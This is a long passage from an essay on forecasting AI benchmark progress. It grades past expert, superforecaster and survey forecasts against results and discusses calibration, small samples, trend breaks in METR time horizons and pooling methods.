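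| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 0.7 on the logit scale in the first year, but it rose by 2.6, to about 50%. They had forecast 52% for 2025, so models reached about that level roughly three years early.

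But luck had a lot to do with the size of that miss. Google published Minerva, the model that set the record, on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record on 30 June would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some intervals too narrow. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, had no such limit when Steinhardt hired it to predict the MATH score for 2026. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50% by then.

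In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded the next round of forecasts, including his own. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and accuracy on MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month and could have read his forecasts.

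He also published his reasoning, which makes his forecast easier to judge. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine them adding 14 points. The actual gain was 19 points. Most of the sources he listed contributed, but he forgot that bigger models usually get more training data too.

The rule for deciding the outcome mattered about as much as the forecast. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt et al., 2022) counted the highest score reported in a paper or through a company's official channels, provided that the model hadn't trained on the test set. The paper that reported the 69.6% score included another method that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the rule excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool that runs code, and readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that would have counted.

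### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

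| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster's values should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average near 50%. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

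The same improvement in language models raised all four results, so multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives a 0.003% chance of all four outcomes happening, exaggerates how wrong they were. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest of the four probabilities, 2.3%. For the experts it would be 8.6%, which is low but plausible.

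This wasn't general pessimism about technology, because the same people were much too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50.

Over all 38 questions with known results, individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The group's median forecast was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. However, most of those questions weren't about AI. Many were about rare events, where predicting no change is nearly always right, whereas the same prediction would have been very wrong for MATH in 2022.

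### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about the year ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and answers, and Epoch AI later reviewed the results. Most respondents were AI Digest followers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the sample did not represent the general public.

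Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported much higher scores on two of the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

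These are good forecasts. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average. Forecasts that repeated the starting scores would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 with o3's scores included.

The typical miss was about 0.6 on the logit scale, with RE-Bench measured against its estimated maximum of 1.82. This is slightly smaller than the 0.8 made up for the earlier example, in which a score was forecast at 73%. Using 0.6 lowers the chance of that score reaching 80% from 31% to 26%. The 0.6 comes from real forecasts, but five benchmarks from a single year are too few to estimate it precisely.

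People who forecast FrontierMath scores before the o3 announcement were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups produced a median very close to the actual result.

Faulty problems limited scores on the old FrontierMath to about 57%, so a score of 40.7% was roughly 71% of the achievable maximum. Epoch AI's reviewer had once thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, and later counted this as a mistake. Given the faulty problems, 75% looks like a much better judgment of what models could do, although it was still a bad forecast of the published score.

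On SWE-bench Verified, forecasts were too high. Some forecasters started from o3's 71.7% and expected scores to keep climbing quickly, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and the question allowed only one. The median forecast was also above the ceiling of about 84% that OpenAI's audit implies for a model that hasn't seen the answers.

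The reviewer doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall, because the models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. But leaked answers may account for some of those solutions.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The organisers had told respondents that the best score was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. If respondents had predicted the same rise on the logit scale from 45%, their median would have been about 71%, which would have cut the error by almost half.

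Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because those scores would attract scrutiny. This may be another reason the Cybench forecasts were low.

The OSWorld forecast is the hardest to grade. The benchmark's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from different versions of the test. The reviewer also corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13.

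### People and a fitted curve

Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for almost the same date, using a trend in user ratings instead of human judgment. This makes it possible to compare a survey with a fitted curve on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Survey median, end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
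| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

The curve was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much further off on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench comparison is unfair, because the table shows forecasts for the best available setups on the other two benchmarks. RE-Bench had no public scores for such setups, so Pimpale and colleagues could only forecast how a model would do with little elicitation. Their forecasts with little elicitation were only 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench.

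The missing RE-Bench tasks also make the result uncertain. If the best model had made no progress on the other two, its average over all seven would be 0.81, still above the curve's 0.73, so the curve was too low either way. The survey's 1.1 might be less accurate than it looks, because the full average could be well above or below 1.13. Epoch AI also had no RE-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which may have done better than Gemini 3 Pro, the model whose score it used.

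The human forecasts and the curve were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. This could be chance, since two forecasters who each miss high or low at random would miss in the same direction as each other on both benchmarks a quarter of the time. More likely, the errors had the same causes. Both forecasts were based on scores published by early 2025, when few people had tried hard to improve Cybench results, and neither allowed for faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

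Averaging the two forecasts would therefore have helped very little. On Cybench the average is 64%, which is 18 points too low. When a survey and a trend line are both based on the same few scores, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

### Revenue and risk levels

The survey also asked about the wider effects of AI. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

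The organisers had given $4.7 billion as the starting figure, but the OpenAI part of it was from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast to this higher figure gives about $22 billion, which is still far too low. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as in earlier years, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

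By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of a risk before the end of 2025:

| Risk | Median probability | Outcome, according to Epoch AI |
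|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | none, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score for the three questions with an outcome is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected the chemical and biological question to have no valid answer. Without that question, the average improves to 0.14, so whether the forecasters did better than answering 50% every time depends on the disputed decision to count it.

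These outcomes are also OpenAI's judgments of its own models, so respondents had to predict what the company would be willing to say as well as what its models could do. Epoch AI thinks the respondents' main error was about biology. Many doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's ratings later implied that models could.

### Why a close median doesn't show calibration

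Suppose one person gives an 80% interval of 38 to 42% for FrontierMath and another gives 5 to 90%. Both could have a median of 40%, and the result of 40.7% is inside both intervals. But they would assign very different probabilities to a score above 60%, and we can't tell from this one result which of them to believe.

A calibrated forecaster's medians should miss fairly often. If errors are roughly normal, half of results should fall more than about halfway from the median to the edge of the 80% interval. A forecaster whose medians are nearly exact every time is probably giving intervals that are too wide.

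Fewer than four in ten of those who answered a question about a benchmark also gave an 80% interval. Epoch AI counted how many of the intervals contained the result:

| Question | Number of intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
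| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. However, this tests calibration on only five related outcomes, because many predictions share one result, as with FiveThirtyEight's daily forecasts. If Cybench had ended at 65%, nearly all forecasters might have looked underconfident. The share for OSWorld also seems to be based on the uncorrected result of 66.3%, and the true share is probably lower.

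Even so, the table is some evidence against severe overconfidence on benchmarks. The best example is Cybench, where 70% of the intervals contained the result even though it was 20 points above the median. The revenue forecasts are more worrying, because more than four in ten intervals missed the result even though everyone could see how fast revenue had grown before.

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before the result is known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027. One question was about the share of human participants that the best off-the-shelf model would beat in a major programming contest. The answers disagreed so much that no possible result falls inside more than half of the intervals. At least half the respondents will therefore be wrong, compared with about a tenth if their intervals were well calibrated.

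The available intervals for the curve are for dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected RE-Bench to reach the expert baseline around December 2026. A score of 1.13 by the end of 2025 means this happened about a year earlier, but still within their interval of nearly eight years. Such a wide interval would have been hard to miss, so this is weak evidence that the method gives good intervals.

The other central forecasts were scores of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and 90% on Cybench around December 2026. As predicted, no model had reached either score by the end of 2025.

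### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

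This benchmark is weak evidence for the institute's conclusion that experts are substantially underestimating progress, though the conclusion may well be right. As one reader commented under the article, the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. A model that would solve 20% of such problems in the long run has about a 16% chance of solving five or more out of 15. Because the question counts the best score by any model, one lucky run is enough to determine the outcome.

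The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026, from a survey that opened on 20 April:

| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 80% horizon first reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
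| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast. The other two groups' medians were only 10 to 13% above METR's figure, with most of a year left in the forecast period.

The experts' median of 3.4 hours corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months from the start of the survey, which is also the long-run rate in METR's original paper. With a doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The experts may have had other reasons for choosing 3.4 hours, but extending the older, slower trend would have produced the same forecast.

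The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Someone who expects 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030 is predicting 1.2 doublings in that time, or around three years per doubling. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts probably do expect a sharp slowdown, but it would be worth asking them directly whether they meant to predict one.

Unlike the panel's forecast, which was too low, the earlier prediction from Anthropic's internal index was too high. It put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 5.5 hours, 1.8 times the measured value, even though the index had fitted past horizons almost perfectly.

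Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 people in AI Digest's 2025 survey, but her next forecast turned out too low. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. According to Cotra, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she writes that her forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

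METR's November update uses new tasks, so the year-end grades for the time-horizon forecasts may depend on which set of tasks graders use. AI Digest has also repeated its survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists topics including benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI helps people do something). Nobody can grade those forecasts in full until the year is over.

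### Which way forecasts miss

The first year of the Hypermind contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey cover 13 AI results. Eleven were higher than forecasters expected, and two, adversarial CIFAR-10 and SWE-bench Verified, were lower. But the forecasts for two of the eleven were almost exact, and MATH and MMLU each appear twice. Most of the rest reflect the same improvement in language models, so there were far fewer than eleven independent surprises.

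Older forecasts erred less consistently in one direction. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts that found weak and inconclusive signs that people had instead expected progress too soon.

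A forecaster could try to correct for the usual direction of error by adding the average past miss to each new forecast. For the 2025 survey, that average is 0.23 on the logit scale, which would turn a forecast of 50% into 56%. But its standard error is about 0.27, even if the five misses are treated as independent, so the survey alone doesn't justify a correction. The 2022 results would justify a large one, but forecasters have seen those results, and many have already raised their expectations.

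A benchmark's score at the time of the forecast may be a better guide than a general correction. The biggest underestimates came on tests with low early scores, such as MATH at 6.9% and FrontierMath at 2%, where a single new model could raise the record by 20 or 40 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the best reported score was already above 70% when many people answered, and their forecasts were too high. This pattern fits an S-curve with a ceiling below 100%. A forecaster should therefore give substantial probability to a much higher result on a new benchmark with a score near zero. If models already solve most of the tasks, it makes more sense to check how many of the remaining ones anyone can solve.

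## How few comparable past cases there are

The 13 graded AI results amount to far fewer than 13 separate cases. A forecaster has to decide how many separate cases there are before fitting a mapping to results like these or checking one against them.

### What counts as one case

There are at least three ways to count past cases. Counting each model release gives hundreds. Counting each benchmark, followed from its first scores until saturation, gives a few dozen. Counting each generation of models, such as the reasoning models that began with o1, gives only a handful.

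Two outcomes are separate cases only if one could have turned out differently while the other stayed the same. When a company releases a better model, scores on maths, programming and science tests usually rise together, so gains on ten benchmarks are closer to one case than to ten.

Benchmarks overlap enough that a model's missing scores can be predicted from its known ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collects 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and introduces a method for predicting the rest. With a five-point margin on the true scores, the predictions put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because a strong model and a weak one are easy to order. Still, a score that can be predicted from a model's other scores adds little evidence.

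A single benchmark also contains fewer independent cases than its number of runs and tasks suggests. METR runs each model several times on each task. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen calculated that if those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were. The 228 tasks also belong to only 79 families of similar tasks. When Fithian and Nguyen tested their statistical model, they held out whole families so that it wouldn't be tested on near-copies of the tasks it was fitted to.

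For elections, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work out what correlated results are worth. Suppose a forecaster calls $N$ states in each of $T$ elections, a single call has variance $\sigma^2$, and calls in the same election have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

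$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}$$

More states shrink the first term, but only more elections shrink the second. Rearranging the formula gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = T \times \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

For AI, $N$ can be the number of benchmarks and $T$ the number of years. The correlations in this table are invented:

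| Benchmarks forecast each year | Independent results per year if ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If benchmark results within a year have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they give no more information than two independent results, however many benchmarks there are. A survey with 100 benchmarks would therefore take a lot more work than one with five and be hardly more informative about whether its forecasters are accurate.

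### Costa's audit

A mapping also needs the right pairs of measurements, which are scarcer than models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the public record couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. He instead audited the record for 62 AI systems, using evidence available up to 12 August 2026. Of these systems, 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

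To learn how training compute relates to time horizons, a forecaster needs both numbers for the same model:

| | Closed | Open-weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR 50% horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

One column of data covers 43 models and the other covers 26, but only seven models appear in both. Whether a compute figure exists depends on the developer and the date, so the gaps aren't random. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, so a line through the seven describes an earlier period. Costa draws such a line but doesn't treat it as a stable law, because compute, algorithms, data and test setups all changed together.

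He also looked at where the numbers came from. Of 71 quantitative results in his record, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. Although 16 sources appear at least once, the results are as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had supplied equal shares. (This is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.)

The 52 results match two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 models. Both come from the same runs on the same tasks, so it seems fairer to count each model once. METR's share is then 26 out of 45, or 58%, which is still a lot from one set of tasks. If METR's time estimates are systematically wrong, all the horizons share the error, and nobody else has a long series on the same models that could reveal it. Costa stresses that he is not criticizing METR, whose documentation made his analysis possible.

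His last test was whether results from successive versions of a benchmark belong on one chart. Seven models had horizons on both METR's original suite and the one it expanded in January 2026. Costa fitted

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

A $\beta$ of 1 would mean that the new suite changes every horizon by the same factor, which wouldn't affect the growth rate. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a tenfold increase on the old suite becomes a 16-fold increase on the new one, with a range of about 10 to 25 across the interval. A seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months just from changing the tasks.

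Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model accounts for the result. Costa's regression treats the old horizons as exact. Noise in them would flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper.

He repeated the exercise with six models that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 using logits, 1.312 using plain percentages and 1.984 using logarithms. The new test looks like a shifted copy of the old one only on the logit scale, where the slope is close to 1. Six models are too few to show which scale is right, and MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options anyway.

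The audit is a preprint by a single author, who selected the 62 systems for their importance and for the analysis he had planned. He lists four known systems that he left out. The 73.2% therefore describes only his sample, and someone who collected chatbot ratings instead would get a very different figure. The count of seven depends less on his selection. A wider search would probably find a few more models with both numbers, but METR has measured only a few dozen models in total, and many of their developers keep training compute secret.

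### What seven points do to an interval

A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 times the typical scatter on either side of the forecast when there are plenty of past cases, but 2.57 times when the forecast comes from a line fitted to seven. The forecaster has to estimate the scatter from the same seven points, and fitting the line in effect uses up two of them. An estimate from the remaining five could easily be too small, so statisticians use Student's *t* distribution, which widens the interval to allow for that.

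Uncertainty in the line itself widens the interval further. The next table assumes evenly spaced cases and a forecast two steps beyond the last one:

| Past cases | Multiplier for scatter alone | Multiplier with uncertainty in the line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.30 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 2.57 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 2.2 |

Suppose the line predicts a horizon of 40 hours, and past models typically fell about 35% above or below it (a scatter of 0.3 on the natural-log scale). Using a multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval of 22 to 72 hours, but with seven cases the correct interval is 13 to 120 hours. Both intervals assume that the points scatter independently around a straight line, which is optimistic when several come from the same company.

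A forecaster who uses the size of past forecast misses instead of the line has a similar problem. The typical miss in the 2025 survey was 0.6 on the logit scale, based on five benchmarks. Even if those misses were independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true typical miss would run from about 0.37 to 1.5. For the earlier example of a score forecast at 73%, the chance of reaching 80% could then be between 15% and 40%.

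Political scientists have long had too few past cases to work with. Many predict presidential elections from the fundamentals, using models fitted to fewer than 20 elections. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most of these forecasters overstate their precision. The forecasters generally overlooked uncertainty in their estimated coefficients, their choice of model, and the step from the popular vote to the Electoral College. Using the elections from 1952 to 2012, Lauderdale and Linzer conclude that a 95% interval should extend about 7 percentage points either side of the forecast for a candidate's national vote share, and about 10 points either side for a state vote share.

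This changes the odds a lot. A candidate expected to get 52% of the two-party vote has a 71% chance of winning the popular vote if the interval is ±7 points. If a forecaster claims ±4 points, the chance becomes 84%.

Later results make the ±7 look about right. Grimmer and colleagues list the average error of published forecasts of this type for each of the eight elections from 1992 to 2020. Those errors were typically 2.6 points. Multiplying by 2.31, the small-sample multiplier for eight results, gives an interval of about ±6. The interval for a single forecast should be somewhat wider, because averages of many forecasts tend to be more accurate than single ones.

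### How long it takes to check a forecaster

Suppose someone publishes 80% intervals that really contain the outcome only 60% of the time. How many outcomes would we need to notice? For a stated coverage of $p_0$ and a true coverage of $p_1$, the usual formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

This is the number that gives an 80% chance of detecting the problem at the standard 5% significance level. For intervals that should contain 80% of outcomes:

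| True coverage | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 16 |
| 60% | about 36 |
| 70% | about 137 |
| 75% | about 530 |

A yearly survey of five benchmarks whose results have a correlation of 0.5 produces the equivalent of 1.7 independent outcomes each time. Getting to 36 would take more than 20 years, and by then none of the original benchmarks would still be in use.

Grimmer and colleagues got even more discouraging results for presidential elections. They calculated how many elections it would take for a forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin. FiveThirtyEight had picked three of the previous four winners, and a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would need 24 years, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

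A further test compared serious forecasts with each other. It treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate thousands of years of elections, so the 2020 forecast was perfect by construction. Distinguishing that forecast from The Economist's took 84 years of elections using Brier scores for individual states, and more than 4,000 years using the average error in electoral votes. Even FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast took 56 years to rule out on the state scores. Real elections would take longer, because American politics changes and the simulation didn't account for that.

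Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's forecast, answered in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). His main objection is again to scoring wins instead of margins, which gives a model that predicted the Republican landslide of 1984 no more credit than a correct coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would still need 48 years to beat the coin, but that calculation also counts only wins and losses.

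G. Elliott Morris, by then at FiveThirtyEight, said in the same exchange that a coin-flipper would get many easy states wrong, because it wouldn't take into account that Wyoming always votes Republican and Connecticut always votes Democratic. He suggested a tougher comparison, with a pundit who predicts that each state will vote much as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed testing forecasts by their profits in prediction markets, where he suspects the coin-flipper would lose a lot of money.

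Gelman and Morris both had forecasts to defend, but they're right that it's easy to beat a coin flip once margins count. Gelman agrees with his critics about comparing serious forecasts with each other. He says it's essentially impossible to choose between reasonable forecasts on their record alone, and he doesn't claim that his own is the best.

A few years of results are enough for AI forecasters to reject a forecast that scores will never change, but they don't provide enough evidence to choose between two sensible curves whose predictions for a year from now differ by five points.

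Forecasters' short track records are misleading when the events they forecast are rare. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, people who say 0% have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. Forecasters who always expect the current trend to continue have the same advantage until the trend changes.

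### When the trend changes

If models' 50% horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 207 days, close to METR's original estimate of seven months, it will reach 54 hours in a year. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 128 hours. A forecaster's choice of which past years to use in estimating the trend can therefore matter more than the scatter around it.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update, METR's original suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. The update supported that suggestion, with a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for models from 2025 alone. At a three-month doubling time, a 16-hour time horizon would grow to 256 hours in a year. The post's writer expected growth to return to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand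 reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months shows no sign of that yet, although it comes from new tasks.

Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their combined index. When they fitted two straight lines to it, the best-fitting breakpoint was April 2024. The index grew by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as fast.

But their method often finds accelerations that aren't there. When they ran it on simulated data with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only 2.6 times as likely when progress had accelerated as when it hadn't, so it should raise a forecaster's confidence in an acceleration from 30% to about 53%. The 2024 result also fell just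 short of their threshold for a positive, which was a doubling of the growth rate.

False alarms are common because a search tries many possible dates. The standard tool is the Chow test. For one candidate date, it compares the squared error of a single line, $S_1$, with that of separate lines before and after, $S_2$:

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

A large $F$ means that two lines fit much better than one. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about research experiments with human experts' judgment, includes a search of this kind. It calculates $F$ at every release date with at least three models on each side and takes the largest value. The largest of many values will often be high by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.

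The search placed a break in December 2025. The measure of research judgment doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months if each simulated rerun of the analysis re-estimates the break date, and 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date stays fixed. Many published trend breaks are reported with only the narrower kind of interval, which treats the date as known.

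The 2024 change could be a product of measurement. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which AI companies have worked especially hard on. The change of task suite may also have contributed, but Costa estimates that it would raise measured growth by about 21%, or 39% at the top of his interval, which is less than the 75% increase from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time.

Another possible cause is that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, since the leading models of 2024 had horizons in that range. Fithian and Nguyen plotted each model's ability directly, rescaled to fit METR's chart, instead of converting it into a human time. The result was almost identical to METR's published horizons. The overall rise therefore doesn't depend on the conversion to human time, and Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that it looks exponential.

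Commenters on the forum post saw rapid growth in 80% horizons up to o3, then a return to roughly the earlier slope. If they are right, part of the recent rise in 50% horizons could be noise. One commenter pointed out that a METR employee had said the same about Opus 4.6 and other recent models.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits S-curves to METR's data, one for base models and one for reasoning. On this fit, growth in base-model capability stopped accelerating in November 2024. The paper projected that reasoning would soon reach the same point and that the combined curve would then level off. METR's later estimates have kept rising. The combined curve matches the past data more closely than METR's exponential does, but it has more adjustable parameters, and by the paper's own account the comparison isn't rigorous. As with benchmark ceilings, early data can't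 show where such a curve will flatten.

The speed-up in 2024 was probably real. Two measures built in different ways both show it, so a quirk in METR's tasks is unlikely to explain it. But the measures cover many of the same models, so they are evidence of a single event. Its cause is less clear. The usual explanation is reasoning models, but the first of them, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break that Ho and colleagues found. The date of that break may be imprecise.

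The bigger problem for forecasting is that this is one case. METR's series starts in 2019, and one change of trend in about seven years suggests a 13% chance of another in any given year, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 55%. Counting the December 2025 break as a second case wouldn't narrow the interval much. The record contains almost no information about when the trend will next change, or in which direction.

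### Getting more out of few cases

Several methods can stretch a small sample. Each one adds an assumption that the sample is too small to test.

The most useful is probably hierarchical pooling. A new benchmark has too few scores to give a reliable growth rate, so the forecaster combines them with the growth rates of older benchmarks. With $y_{b,t}$ for the logit of the best score on benchmark $b$ at time $t$, one version is

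$$y_{b,t} = \alpha_b + \beta_b t + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{b,t}$$

$$\beta_b \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \gamma_t \sim N(0, \omega^2)$$

Each benchmark has its own starting level $\alpha_b$ and growth rate $\beta_b$. The growth rates vary around an average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The term $\gamma_t$ is a shock shared by all benchmarks in year $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation.

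Leaving the shared shock aside, and treating $\mu$ and $\tau$ as known, the pooled growth rate is a weighted average. If the new benchmark's own scores give an estimate $\hat\beta_b$ with a standard error of $s_b$, it is

$$\frac{\hat\beta_b/s_b^2 + \mu/\tau^2}{1/s_b^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

Suppose three early scores suggest growth of 2.0 logits a year, with a standard error of 1.0, while older benchmarks averaged 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled estimate is 1.36, close to the older benchmarks' average. If more scores reduce the standard error to 0.25 and still suggest growth of 2.0, the pooled estimate rises to 1.84. The weights shift toward the new scores as data arrive, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide when to stop relying on old benchmarks.

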